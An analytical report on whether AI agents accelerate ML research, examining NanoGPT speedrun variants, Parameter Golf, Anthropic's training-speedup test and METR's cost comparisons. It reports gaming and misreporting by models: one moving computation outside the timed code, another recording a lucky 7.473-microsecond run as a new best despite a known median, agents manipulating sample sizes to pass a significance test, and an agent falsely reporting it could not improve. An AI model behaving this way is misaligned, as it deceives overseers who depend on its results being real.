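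### Fast progress without a comparison group

OpenAI says that agents changed the pace of the competition. This is plausible, but we don't know how quickly the score would have fallen without them, because nearly everyone used agents and nobody had held the contest before under the same rules. Comparing the few entrants who didn't use agents with everyone else wouldn't solve the problem. The two groups probably differed in skill, time and computing power, and people in both could copy published techniques that agents had found.

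Progress is often fast at the start of a contest, even without AI agents. In 2024, people cut the NanoGPT training time by 30% in nine days, more than a year before the first record credited to an agent. Parameter Golf had a baseline that was easy to beat, over 1,000 participants and the chance of a job interview at OpenAI. Runpod also offered participants $1 million worth of computing, and they used about $250,000 of it.

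Contestants could also draw on ideas from earlier contests. OpenAI praises one participant for adding "new feature mechanisms from scratch", including a table that represents pairs of neighbouring tokens. ClassicLarry had added a very similar table to the NanoGPT program in January, two months before Parameter Golf began. An agent or a person could have reused that idea, which would lower the score quickly without any new research.

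The contest provides better evidence that agents increased the number of attempts than that they sped up progress. OpenAI says agents made experiments cheaper, let more people take part, and let contestants try speculative designs that might otherwise have seemed too time-consuming. But many submissions were small changes to existing top entries, and only 61 of the 1,810 submissions in Paudel and Sheshappanavar's data had a verified place on the leaderboard. In the last eight days, the best verified score improved by 0.6%.

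### Anthropic's 52-fold speedup

The largest of the three gains comes from an internal test at Anthropic, which develops Claude. Anthropic gives each model it releases a program for training a small language model, and tells it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to achieve a speedup of 4 times.

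According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a report on that model's abilities and risks, the starting program trains its model on ordinary processors (CPUs), without the graphics chips that companies use for serious training. The card describes this kind of work as having many possible improvements and an extremely high ceiling. The 4-fold speedup comes from an expert's reference solution and is not the limit of what people can do.

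A program that a model can make 52 times as fast was running at less than 2% of its possible speed. Companies that spend heavily on training are very unlikely to have left room for a similar gain in their own code. Anthropic says in a footnote that the multiple depends heavily on how much room the starting code leaves for improvement and isn't a real-world training speedup. The 36 contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun took nearly two years to make its program 31 times as fast, but they started from a program that already used graphics chips reasonably well. Claude's larger multiple therefore doesn't show that it did more in one test than all of them did in two years.

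Another of Anthropic's tests shows that a speedup multiple means little on its own. In that test, the model speeds up a kernel, and Anthropic estimates that a person would need one hour to make it 4 times as fast, eight hours to make it 200 times as fast and 40 hours to make it 300 times as fast. Eight hours of human work therefore produces a 200-fold speedup on the kernel but perhaps only a 4-fold speedup on the training program. Effort also doesn't grow in proportion to the speedup, since a person would go from 4 to 200 in seven hours but need another 32 to reach 300. Anthropic doesn't give an equivalent estimate for a 52-fold speedup of the training program, so we can't tell how many hours of human work Claude's result represents.

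Comparisons between models on the same starting code are more useful. The speedup was 3 times for Claude Opus 4, 16.5 for Claude Opus 4.5, 34 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 52 for Mythos Preview, or about 1.6, 4.0, 5.1 and 5.7 doublings of speed. Claude clearly got much better at this task within a year. Some of a model's score can depend on its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and instructions. On the kernel test, Opus 4.6 achieved a speedup of 190 times with the standard scaffold and 427 with an experimental one, but a difference of that size couldn't account for the whole rise from 3 to 52.

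Anthropic believes Claude has become superhuman at speeding up steps within a clearly defined experiment. The test supports this in a limited sense, since Claude's solutions are far better than what Anthropic expects a person to produce in a working day. But it doesn't compare Claude with people who have weeks to work on the code, or with the accumulated work of a whole community, which is what an agent has to beat on a mature benchmark. Because all recent Claude models have passed the 4-fold threshold, Anthropic no longer uses the test to rule out dangerous research abilities, even though the speedups are still rising.

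Mythos Preview also cheated in some attempts by moving the computation into a function that ran outside the timed part of the program, so the timed part only looked up the result. Anthropic excluded attempts with problems of this kind, and people checked the highest-scoring ones by hand, so this cheating doesn't explain the average of 52.

Mythos Preview cheated more subtly during ordinary work at the company. After finishing a performance task, it ran about 160 more experiments, most of which reran the same code to get a lucky measurement. It recorded 7.473 microseconds as a new best, although it had noted a stable median of about 7.58. The difference is 1.4%, about the same as the improvement in a typical recent NanoGPT speedrun record.

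## Prime Intellect's agents on the optimizer track, and a human record that kept moving

On the optimizer track, agents and people were lowering the same record in the same weeks of spring 2026. On the main NanoGPT speedrun, by contrast, people had done most of the work before any agent set a record, and in Parameter Golf nearly everyone used agents from the start. Prime Intellect published its agents' logs, so we can see where their ideas came from. It ran two agents on the track in May and tested 18 models on it in August. The best result listed as human fell by 13% in between, so how an agent compares with people depends heavily on which human record we use.

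### Counting steps

The optimizer track uses the same 124-million-parameter model and target loss as the main track but counts training steps. Entrants may change the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule, the weights' starting values and a few settings such as weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step. The model, the training text and the batch size stay fixed. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), which sets agents the same task, also allows only one forward pass per step, so that an entrant can't put the work of two steps into one.

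The track has no time limit, so an optimizer can win even if it makes each step much slower, and a record may have little practical value. Prime Intellect itself isn't convinced that such methods would carry over to training large models.

*Leaderboard*, a table of results for agents working on the track, lists two starting entries from April 2026: 5,625 steps with AdamW, a common version of Adam, and 3,500 with Muon. Muon had therefore already cut the number of steps by 38% when the track began. The best public entry was 3,225 steps when Prime Intellect started its agents.

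As on the main track, a significance test guards against lucky runs. The average loss over several runs, each with a different random seed (the number that determines the weights' starting values), must beat 3.28 by a margin. Prime Intellect's August study required an average of 3.27859 over eight runs, which matches the rule

average loss ≤ 3.28 − 0.004 ÷ √(number of runs)

The margin shrinks with the square root because the random error of an average does too. Prime Intellect puts the chance of passing by luck at about one in a thousand and describes its rule as close to the organisers' own. Even so, the organisers accepted a tuned version of Muon at 3,250 steps, while the same program needed 3,290 to pass Prime Intellect's test.

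### Two agents on idle chips

The May experiment lasted two weeks and used two agents, Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7. They worked in four rounds, one of which allowed only new ideas. The table takes its run counts from Prime Intellect's *Autonomous Speedrunning Experiment*, the public archive of the logs, and its best results from the company's report.

| Round | Claude Code: runs | Claude Code: best steps | Codex: runs | Codex: best steps |
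|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 605 | 3,100 | 2,165 | 3,205 |
| New ideas only | 81 | no improvement | 254 | no improvement |
| Second | 459 | 3,040 | 2,729 | 3,037 |
| Third | 1,059 | 2,930 | 3,076 | 2,950 |

Codex made nearly four times as many runs as Claude and finished 20 steps behind. The 20-step gap is too small to show which agent is better, because in the August study two attempts by the same model typically differed by about 54 steps after a day.

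The agents weren't fully autonomous. Prime Intellect counts about 100 human interventions, most of them only to check what an agent was doing, but others changed the outcome. Early on, staff had to tell the agents to keep improving on each new record and not stop once they had beaten 3,500 steps, although the written instructions already said this. Staff also stepped in when an agent broke the rules or spent too long on one method.

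Claude often stopped by itself. Bakouch, who ran the experiment, says it would work for nine or ten hours, report that it couldn't improve the record, and wait, which left it idle for about a third of the time. Forty-seven hours into the first round, it ended its loop with the word "exhausted" and did nothing for two and a half hours, until someone told it to continue. Its best result in that round was 3,100 steps, but the same model later reached 2,930. Claude's reports that it couldn't improve the record were therefore poor evidence that the benchmark was near its ceiling.

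### Where the winning ideas came from

Between the second and third rounds, people overtook both agents and brought the record to 2,990 steps. Prime Intellect restarted the agents a day or two before publishing its results, this time with the latest public entries to build on. Claude then beat the human record by 60 steps, or 2%, and Codex beat it by 40.

Claude chose the combination of parts in its winning program and tuned the settings, but most of the parts came from other people. The contributor nilin had published two of them, Contra-Muon and radial damping. Contra-Muon modifies Muon's update after Muon has evened out the strengths of the patterns in that update. Radial damping weakens the part of an update that only makes a layer's weights larger or smaller overall. Another contributor, kaiyue-wen, had introduced a minimum size for each update relative to the weights. For some layers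 Claude used SOAP, a published optimizer that applies Adam in a rotated set of coordinates.

Claude also removed parts in a pruning round, switching off one component at a time and retuning some of the others. This saved about 20 steps, a third of the final lead over the human record. Two of the parts it switched off, Soft-Muon and a light version of an optimizer called NorMuon, were human inventions that Codex kept. But the agents rarely pruned without prompting, and Prime Intellect thanks Keller Jordan, who created the speedrun, for reminding its staff to have them prune.

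Luck played a part in which ideas the agents found. Claude came across Contra-Muon in the first round only because it had stopped working and, when someone restarted it, downloaded the newest public entries. Neither agent did this reliably once a session was under way. Codex first tested MuonEq about 74 hours after it first tested NorMuon, even though the two methods are nearly the same, except that NorMuon rescales the update after Muon evens it out and MuonEq does so before.

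If we credit each improvement to whoever held the record, human entries account for about four-fifths of the fall from 3,225 steps to 2,930, measured on a logarithmic scale, and the agents account for the rest. This method undercounts the agents' contribution because they were ahead of the public record for most of the two weeks but lose credit for every step that people later matched. In another respect it gives them too much credit, since the last 60 steps they cut depended on human entries that were only days or weeks old.

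### Is recombination enough?

Prime Intellect concludes that the agents were good at tuning and combining methods, but struggled to come up with original ideas and needed new human records to keep improving. Bakouch had expected them to invent something new. He says they combined papers in clever ways but produced no new optimizer or mechanism.

The same criticism applies to most human entries. By METR's ratings, imported and adapted ideas produced 87% of the progress on the main speedrun. A person who had combined Contra-Muon with SOAP, removed the harmful parts and saved 60 steps would have received full credit for a record. Several human entries on the optimizer track saved far fewer steps. Claude puts some of them at 25 steps each in a thank-you note that Prime Intellect asked it to write to the contributors.

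So the agents' reliance on other people's ideas is no reason to discount their record, but it limits how much they could speed up progress on the benchmark. An agent that mostly recombines existing ideas can shorten the time between an idea's publication and its best use, but not for long if people stop publishing. The May results fit this pattern. With their own notes and each other's, both agents got to about 3,040 steps, and they went below 3,000 only after seeing the new human entries.

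The round restricted to new ideas tested invention directly. Each idea had to pass a check that it was more than a known method or a change of settings. The agents wrote up many ideas, which Prime Intellect thought covered a good range, but none improved on the baseline.

This is a real failure, but the test was small. The two agents made 335 runs in that round, about 3% of the total and an eighth as many as in the first round. They also often tested unfamiliar optimizers unfairly, adjusting the settings specific to a new optimizer without first retuning the learning rate, then dropping it when it did badly. They rejected SOAP this way in the first round, yet both winning programs in the third round used it. Some of the new ideas could have failed for the same reason. People's new ideas usually fail too, as the Yale students' new optimizers did. To tell whether agents are worse at invention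 than people, we would need to know how many new ideas people test for each one that works.

### Eighteen models without the internet

The May experiment couldn't separate an agent's ability from the value of what it copied. For *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026, Prime Intellect cut off internet access and gave the same task to 18 models in 153 runs. Each run used a machine with eight H200 chips, and the longest lasted more than eight days. The agents started from the tuned Muon program at 3,290 steps and were told only that a better method existed.

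To claim a record, an agent had to train its program eight times on fixed seeds, and a script it couldn't edit checked the average. Prime Intellect added these restrictions because models in earlier runs had manipulated the sample size to pass the statistical test. A separate model audited the runs every hour. It found no cheating in hundreds of reports, so the company eventually switched it off and checked the results in other ways.

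The best result was 2,726 steps, by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Claude Opus 5 reached 2,920 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reached 2,930. All three equalled or beat the May record without access to anyone else's entries, though the newer models' training data may have described some of the methods. Prime Intellect again found no fundamentally new method, and says the techniques behind the best results all resemble published ones.

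GPT-5.5 reached 2,950 steps in the May experiment but got no lower than 3,234 in August. It ran for just over a day in August, compared with two weeks in May, so the lack of public entries may explain only part of the difference. But Codex had also struggled in May before it received outside help, reaching 3,296 steps alone in the first round and 3,205 after reading Claude's notes.

The models mostly found the same ideas, but the better ones tested them more carefully. Weaker models rejected a family of methods after one bad run, or took a crash in their own code as evidence against the idea. Grok 4.5 twice missed the benefit of normalising the rows of the update because of its own scaling errors. Stronger models repeated borderline tests on three seeds, retried failed ideas when the rest of the program had changed, and removed parts that had stopped helping. Kimi K3 deleted two components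 that had contributed to its previous record after a new normalisation made them useless. When Fable 5 could no longer find single changes that helped, it began to test pairs of changes that were each harmful alone, and one late retest saved 31 steps.

The best agents also learned to measure noise. Prime Intellect had deliberately not told them that two runs of the same program on the same seed give slightly different losses, because the chips' arithmetic isn't perfectly repeatable. This variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so an agent that knows about it can compare two programs on one seed and detect a difference that changing seeds would hide, without using more compute. Agents discovered the same-seed variation in 42 runs, and several redesigned their tests around it. In May, by contrast, Codex had sometimes stopped runs before the learning rate had finished falling,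 which makes the final loss hard to judge.

Some agents tested a method outside the training program before trying it in training. Kimi K3 searched for new coefficients for Muon's formula and found some that brought the strength of every pattern to within 0.1% of 1. In training, the more exact formula gave a slightly worse loss (3.2890 instead of 3.2868), so Kimi abandoned it. The idea was sensible and the result informative, although a human contestant could have found the answer in the project's documentation.

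The software around the model seems to have mattered less than the model. *Prime Agent* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with Prime Intellect's agent software and with an alternative, and found that the choice of software had little effect on the final records compared with the noise. Kimi K3, for example, reached 2,930 steps with Prime Agent and 2,974 with its maker's software. This 44-step difference is smaller than the typical difference between two attempts with the same software.

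### The gap-closed score

Prime Intellect scores each model by how much of the distance between the starting program and the human record it covers:

gap closed = (starting steps − agent's steps) ÷ (starting steps − human record)

Measured against the human record of 2,600 steps, Fable 5's score is (3,290 − 2,726) ÷ (3,290 − 2,600) = 564 ÷ 690, or 81.7%. The score depends heavily on which human record is used, so 81.7% should not be read as four-fifths of human ability. Against the record of 2,990 steps from three months earlier, the same result is 564 ÷ 300, or 188%.

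The table shows both versions for six models. The step counts come from Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, and the last column uses the May record instead.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Final steps | Days | Gap closed (2,600) | Gap closed (2,990) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 82% | 188% |
| Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 54% | 123% |
| Kimi K3 (Prime Agent) | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 | 52% | 120% |
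| Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 | 39% | 91% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 | 36% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 | 8% | 19% |

Three of the six models beat the human record from May, but none beats the one from August. The models rank in the same order against either record, so the score is more useful for comparing them with each other than with people. The score will also keep changing with the record. If someone lowers the record to 2,500 steps, Fable 5's score will drop to 71%, even though its program will be no worse.

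The two ends of the gap also come from slightly different tests. The starting figure of 3,290 comes from Prime Intellect's rule, under which the tuned Muon program needed 40 more steps than the organisers required, while the 2,600 comes from a public entry. If that entry also needed 40 more steps to pass Prime Intellect's test, Fable 5 would have closed 87% of the gap. The difference in tests matters far less than the choice between the May and August records.

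Even the comparison between models is rough, because they had different amounts of time. Fable 5 made half of its gain on the first day and needed more than a week for the other half. After 24 hours it led Opus 5 by only 35 steps, less than the typical difference between two attempts by the same model. But Prime Intellect finds that Fable 5 and Opus 5 lead the other models when all are given the same budget of time, experiments or output.

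The company launched at least three attempts for most models, then usually continued only the most promising after about a day. This saves a lot of computing, but it may miss late breakthroughs. In July, Bakouch showed early results from runs of up to six days in which agents could search for papers. Kimi K2.7 overtook Codex on the fourth day of those runs. In the August results, the same model is near the bottom, at 3,240 steps after 1.6 days. Stopping runs early can also make newer models look worse than older ones. Grok 4.6 finished at 3,220 steps after about 14 hours, and Grok 4.5 at 3,120 after nearly three days.

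### Who made the human record?

Prime Intellect calls the 2,600-step result a human record, but it was a proposed entry that the organisers hadn't yet accepted, and the company doesn't say who wrote it or what tools they used. AI could easily have contributed despite the label, although the evidence doesn't show that it did. The Yale students had used Claude and GPT-5.5 for their record on the main speedrun, and several groups were running automated research on the same code. Prime Intellect had also submitted its own agents' best programs to the project in May, so later entrants could start from those.

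The meaning of Fable 5's 81.7% depends on whether the human record was set with AI help. If someone got to 2,600 steps without AI, then a person, or a community of people, was still ahead of the best agent. If they used agents, the score compares an agent working alone with a person who had an agent, the internet and everyone's earlier entries. The remaining 126 steps would then measure the value of those advantages and would be little evidence of whether people are better researchers than agents. Agents' progress could even lower agents' scores, since each improvement that people take from an agent improves the human record that agents are scored against.

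The track is too new to show whether agents sped up progress. Bakouch described it in July as a few months old, so we can't compare its pace before and after coding agents became common, as we can on the main speedrun. METR complains more generally that the size of AI-assisted contributions to the speedrun and similar problems is hard to judge against human effort. Prime Intellect's study also had no comparison group of people working without AI from the same starting program.

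The later record helps show how far ahead of people the agents were in May. Somebody got well below 2,930 steps within about three months. If the record fell from 2,990 to 2,600 at a steady proportional rate, it would have passed 2,930 after roughly two weeks. On that assumption, the agents' record by itself brought progress forward by at most two weeks. The true effect was smaller if people were improving the record faster than average in May, as they had been just before. It was larger if the 2,600-step entry built on the agents' program, or if its author also used agents.

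## Replaying past progress: how much of the human record agents can recover

Prime Intellect's scores depend on which human record it uses, because people keep lowering the record. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving an agent a program that once held the record and comparing its gain with the gains that people made next. This also avoids saturation, because people's later gains show that the old record could be improved at least that much. An agent that stops improving before that point hasn't run out of room to improve. However, the later records may already be in the model's training data.

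### Nineteen records, with and without hints

Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, turned the first 21 NanoGPT records into 19 tasks. In each task, an agent starts from one record's training script and tries to match the speed of the next. They left out one record because its gain came entirely from upgrading PyTorch. The score is

fraction of speedup recovered = (starting time − agent's time) ÷ (starting time − next record's time)

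An agent scores 0 if it gains nothing and 1 if it matches the next record. The twelfth record, for example, used FlexAttention to cut the time by 2.17 minutes, from 7.2 to 5.03. OpenAI's o3-mini averaged 0.10 on this task, equivalent to a cut of about 13 seconds, to 6.98 minutes. The benchmark's overall score is the average over the 19 tasks, so each record counts equally, whatever the size of its gain.

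The agent may also get a hint about what people changed. The hints come in three forms: pseudocode (an outline of the program in simplified code), a prose description, and a short imitation of a research paper. With a hint, the agent only has to implement a change that is known to work, instead of having to find one first.

Zhao and colleagues tested o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 6,840 runs averaging about ten hours each. Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% of the human speedup on average. With all three hints, o3-mini recovered 46% and R1 recovered 41%, each using its best search method. Claude's best result with any hints was 34%, and Gemini's was 26%.

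The results with hints suggest that these agents struggled both to find ideas and to write working code. O3-mini recovered 40% to 43% with pseudocode, but only 16% to 26% with the prose description of the same change. Even these averages overstate how well some of the models usually did. When Zhao and colleagues averaged only the middle half of the runs, Gemini and Claude scored close to zero. Claude sometimes produced a large speedup, but many of its programs crashed.

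Extra information could also lower scores. FlexAttention came out in August 2024, possibly too late for o3-mini and R1 to have learned about it in training, so the researchers gave both models an explanation with examples. O3-mini's score on the twelfth record fell from 0.10 to 0.06, and R1's from 0.09 to 0.07.

In the main test, the agent starts each task with a fresh copy of the human program, so its mistakes don't carry over. Zhao and colleagues also ran a harder version in which o3-mini, given all three hints, had to build each improvement on its own previous program. It recovered about 60% of the speedup from the second record, but only about 20% from the third, which introduced Muon, compared with 60% when it started from the human program. By the fourth record it recovered nothing. Speedrun progress comes from accumulating many small gains, so an agent that can reproduce single steps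 may still be unable to keep lowering the record.

All four models date from early 2025, and newer ones write experimental code much more reliably.

### A search that took 35.9 minutes down to 19.7

By January 2026, agents could turn most of their ideas into programs that ran. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model writes ideas in plain English and a second step turns them into code. For each idea, the system tries ten versions of the code change at once and uses the first that fits the existing program. It then trains a model with each new program and returns the scores. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 implemented their own ideas, over 90% of the programs for the NanoGPT task ran and produced a valid result.

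The search worked in rounds of 80 ideas. After the first round, half of the new ideas combined the strengths of earlier successes, and the other half had to differ from what the model had already tried. The share of combinations grew with each round. After about 800 ideas, the best program came from Opus 4.5. It combined changes to the design of the model being trained, new settings and an average of the weights from several points in training. On eight H100 chips, it reached the speedrun's target loss in 19.7 minutes, compared with 35.9 for the starting program. The human record at the time was about 2.1 minutes.

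These times are only roughly comparable. The final run used the speedrun's hardware, target loss and model size, but Si and colleagues had adapted the starting program, so its 35.9 minutes doesn't correspond to any point in the public record. To keep the experiments equally long, their search minimised the loss after a fixed 25 minutes rather than the time taken to reach 3.28, and they measured that time only for the winner. An idea that helps over 25 minutes may not be the best way to reach 3.28 quickly.

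The search and the timed run must have differed in some other way too. In the search, the starting program reached a loss of 3.255 within 25 minutes, which beats the target of 3.28. In the timed run, it took 35.9 minutes to reach 3.28. Different hardware could explain this, but whatever the cause, the fall in loss during the search doesn't translate directly into minutes.

Si and colleagues also had stricter evaluation rules than the speedrun. They fixed all the evaluation settings and made the model predict one token at a time, because earlier programs had repeatedly changed attention in ways that revealed future tokens. These differences could matter a good deal for a gain of 1%, but they can't explain why the agents' time was more than nine times the human time.

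The fraction recovered depends on whether it is measured in minutes or on a logarithmic scale. The search cut 16.2 of the 33.8 minutes between its starting program and the human record, or 48%. On a logarithmic scale it covered only 21%, since the time fell by a factor of 1.8 and matching the record would have required a factor of 17. As with other speedrun times, the logarithmic figure is the better guide. The formula that Zhao and colleagues used also measures progress in units of time, but this distorts their results little because each task covers only one record.

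The same system did much better against a weaker human standard. In a second task, it had to find a better way to train a small model to solve mathematics problems. It raised accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% reached by the best student in a Stanford course that had set the same problem as an assignment. It therefore recovered 103% of the human gain. The 0.6-point lead could be luck, because the system chose the best of about 500 ideas, but it clearly matched the best student. The most obvious difference between the tasks is how much work people had already done, which was one class assignment for the mathematics task and a year and a half of public competition for the earlier one.

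Feedback from experiments helped these agents, unlike most of those in the 2025 benchmark. In that benchmark, agents given at most one hint generally did as well when they started each attempt from the original script as when they built on earlier results. In Si and colleagues' test, GPT-5 did significantly better when it could learn from previous rounds than when it generated the same number of ideas independently. But GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 soon stopped improving, and only Opus 4.5 kept finding better programs.

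### Five months of progress in NanoGPT-Bench

In May 2026, Intology, the company behind the Locus agent, published a replay that covers a longer stretch of the speedrun. According to Doroshenko (2026) in *AI Benchmark Digest*, the score is the share of five months of human progress that a coding agent recovers with a fixed budget of H100 time. The better of the two models listed in the digest, Claude Opus 4.6, recovered 9.3%.

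The NanoGPT record fell from 2.35 to 1.43 minutes in just under five months from late October 2025. Recovering 9.3% of those 55 seconds would cut about 5 seconds, or 4% of the starting time. That equals about three typical records, or two weeks of progress at the contest's average pace. An agent that gained this much in a few days would have briefly outpaced the whole community, so a low score doesn't prove that agents are slow. To shorten the full five months, however, an agent would have to keep up that pace.

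The agents' choice of experiments gives some reason to doubt that they could. According to a summary of *NanoGPT-Bench*, Intology tested Codex, Claude Code and autoresearch, and all three used most of their computing to tune settings. Claude Code and autoresearch considered changes to the training algorithm more often than Codex did, but also tended not to implement them. Tuning can produce quick gains, but soon there are no settings left to improve.

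Si and colleagues found that their models proposed a substantial number of algorithmic ideas, although Sonnet 4.5 relied more on tuning settings than the others did. The two results are compatible. Their system asked the model for batches of ideas, told it to make many of them new, and implemented every idea automatically. A coding agent with a fixed budget has to choose between spending an hour on a new algorithm that may not run and using that hour to test several learning rates. If this explains the difference, better instructions or a different budget could raise the score without a better model.

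Intology has a commercial interest in this result, because a low score for general coding agents makes a specialised research system look more valuable. At launch, Intology (2025) called Locus "the first AI system to outperform human experts at AI R&D", based on its results on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that usually take experts several days. Yet the one NanoGPT record credited to Locus was a 0.9% improvement. As in the comparison with the Stanford students, an agent can beat individual experts on a task of a few days and still improve very little on a record that many people have worked on for much longer.

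Independent evidence supports the low score. In METR's runs from record 78, set in March 2026, the best agent made the program about 1.5% faster, roughly a fifth of the improvement in the public record by July. Prime Intellect's best agent closed 81.7% of the gap to the human record on the optimizer track, but it used a newer model, ran for more than eight days and could ignore running time.

Agents may have produced some of the progress that such a comparison counts as human, since a recent five-month window could easily contain one or more of the four records credited to agents, including the one from Locus.

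### Nine targets and no human record

More recent agents have made larger gains on a less mature program. *Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, October 2026) took the training script from Karpathy's autoresearch and set agents nine targets, such as using fewer parameters, less training text or less memory. For each target, the agent must minimise one quantity while keeping the model's loss below 1.05 bits per byte and other resource use within limits. The loss threshold is slightly looser than the original program's score, to give agents room to change the model's structure. Each search gets 100 experiments of up to ten minutes on one A100 chip.

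Chen and colleagues compared six ways of organising the agents' work, each with Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. With Opus 5, they also tested TPE, a conventional search method that uses past results to choose promising values for a fixed list of settings. The table shows results for five of the nine targets. Sequential Search, the simplest agent method, keeps one program, tries one change at a time and gives the agent the history of its experiments.

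| Target | Starting program | TPE | Sequential Search, Opus 5 | Best agent method, Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (millions) | 50.3 | 26.4 | 15.2 | 13.2 |
| Training text to reach the threshold (million tokens) | 399 | 388 | 152 | 152 |
| Training time to reach the threshold (seconds) | 600 | 510 | 210 | 210 |
| Peak training memory (GiB) | 44.0 | 5.9 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| Memory per active request (KiB) | 33,790 | 17,790 | 1 | 1 |

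These results bear on the earlier dispute about whether autoresearch merely repeats older methods for tuning settings. TPE cut the training time by 15%, and the best agents cut it by 65%. The ability to rewrite the program evidently mattered a great deal, although TPE might have done better with more settings to tune.

The size of the gains depends mostly on the starting program. Nobody had tried to minimise the memory it needs to serve a request, so agents could cut that memory by a factor of more than 30,000. Training times are also measured coarsely, because the benchmark checks the loss only every 30 seconds. Every experiment uses the same random seed, so some gains may depend on that seed.

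Arena has no human results for its targets, so it can rank agents but can't show what fraction of human progress they would recover. Even the ranking depends on which model the agents run on. AutoScientists, Gao and colleagues' team of agents, came first with Opus 5. With GPT-6 Astra it scored well below average and used a mean of only 30 of its 100 experiments. GEAR, a method that evolves a population of programs, rose from fourth with Opus 5 to first with GPT-6 Astra. Sequential Search came second with both models, ahead of several much more elaborate systems.

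Chen and colleagues checked whether the discoveries were useful outside these short searches. They gave the collected ideas to a new search for better model quality, then trained the resulting model for an hour. It scored 0.9112 bits per byte on new text, compared with 0.9295 for the original design at almost the same size, a 2% improvement. This is far smaller than most of the gains on individual targets, but it is better evidence that the agents found something useful.

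Several of the agents' 32 main findings resemble recent research. For instance, when they tried to reduce the number of parameters, agents reused the same layers several times and learned a separate adjustment for each pass, which is similar to a design researchers had recently published. The agents may have worked it out from their experiments, or the model may have read about it, and the final program would look much the same either way.

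### When the model has already read the answers

This uncertainty, known as contamination, is most serious when an agent replays an old record, because the speedrun's public history lists what worked next and often includes the code. Knowing about a technique isn't unfair in itself, since people also take ideas from published papers. But most techniques fail on any given program, as the Yale students found, and a model that remembers which changes succeeded can skip most of the failures.

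METR saw this happen in runs that began from record 12, the five-minute record of November 2024. When researchers asked Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 about recent speedrun records, both could name later ones, including those that introduced value embeddings (record 14) and a limit on the model's raw scores (record 18). Opus 4.7 also used this knowledge while working, writing in its log that it would apply "known speedrun improvements", starting with value embeddings. It later chose 8-bit arithmetic for the model's output layer, the change behind record 19, and called it a "known big speedup".

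GPT-5.5 was harder to judge. It never wrote that it was recalling earlier work, but it made changes very similar to records 18, 22 and 24. METR couldn't tell whether it had reached them independently, which is possible because different people could have the same idea for speeding up the same slow code. METR thinks contamination probably improved the agents' results significantly in these runs, so it left the runs out of its main results and started again from record 78.

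The new starting point postdates the training data of every model that METR tested except Opus 4.8, whose data runs to May 2026. METR asked all the models about records after number 78, and none showed knowledge of them. The dates alone are strong evidence that the older models hadn't seen those records. The evidence is weaker for Opus 4.8, because a model may fail to recall a record when asked but still reproduce the idea when it sees the relevant code. A log with no mention of past records doesn't rule out recall either, as GPT-5.5's behaviour in the earlier runs shows.

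Contamination makes high scores harder to trust than low ones. Knowing the later records should raise an agent's score, so the results of under 20% in the 2025 benchmark and 9.3% in NanoGPT-Bench would probably have been no higher without contamination. A high score on the 2025 tasks would mean much less today, because the solutions have been public since early 2025 at the latest and current models have probably seen them. Zhao and colleagues warned that separating memory from real ability would become more important as scores rose.

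Starting from a newer record reduces contamination but weakens the comparison in other ways. METR points out that a recent program may already contain improvements by agents, which leaves fewer of the gains that agents tend to find. Record 78, for example, includes the changes that Station made in record 72. There is also less human progress to compare with. Between the end of Opus 4.8's training data and METR's report in July, people had only about two months to set records that the model couldn't have seen. Over such a short period, a few contributors taking a break could considerably change how much progress people made.

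A developer could also train a model on the speedrun without showing it any later record. The model would then start with practice on this particular program, and its score would overstate how well it does on unfamiliar research. OpenAI has used the speedrun to test GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Prime Intellect, but that doesn't show that OpenAI trained the model on it. METR says neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has disclosed whether it trains models on NanoGPT. Choosing a more recent starting record wouldn't remove the advantage of practice, so METR would prefer to measure agents on several different hard problems.

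## METR's cost comparison of agents and people on the NanoGPT speedrun

METR started its agents from record 78, which avoided most of the contamination but left no long run of later human records to compare them with. Instead, it compared the agents' costs in dollars with an estimate of what the same improvement would have cost in human work. In April, METR had noted that nobody had publicly run agents on this kind of problem at a large budget, so the shape of their cost curve was essentially unknown. In July, it published curves for six models and concluded that agents working alone had so far had a minimal effect on progress in the contest.

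### Where the curves cross

METR's measure, the expenditure horizon, needs two functions of the amount spent, x. One, s_H(x), is the improvement that people would make with that budget, and the other, s_A(x), is the improvement that an agent makes. In a follow-up three days after the main report, METR (2026) defined the horizon formally as the largest budget at which the agent still does at least as well as people:

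horizon = the largest x for which s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x)

METR first estimates what progress costs when people do the work, and assumes a straight line in which each 1% cut in training time costs about $2,500. It then runs an agent and plots its best result so far against the money spent on the language model and the chips. The agent usually gains more at first than people would for the same money, then levels off while the human line keeps rising. The horizon is the budget at which the human line catches up with the agent.

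Claude Opus 4.8 had a horizon of $3,300, meaning that it improved the program more than people would for the same money until spending reached $3,300, after which people did better. People would need $2,500 for each 1% improvement, so $3,300 would get them 3,300 ÷ 2,500 = 1.32%, and Opus must also have gained about 1.3% for that amount. GPT-5.5's horizon of $2,300 corresponds to a gain of 0.92%.

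The horizon is different from the money an agent saves. At its horizon of $3,300, Opus saves nothing, because people would have achieved the same for the same price. The saving is largest at some lower level of spending, where the agent is furthest ahead of the human line, and it is always smaller than the horizon. METR thinks the saving is a somewhat better guide to an agent's economic value, but finds the horizon easier to explain and estimate.

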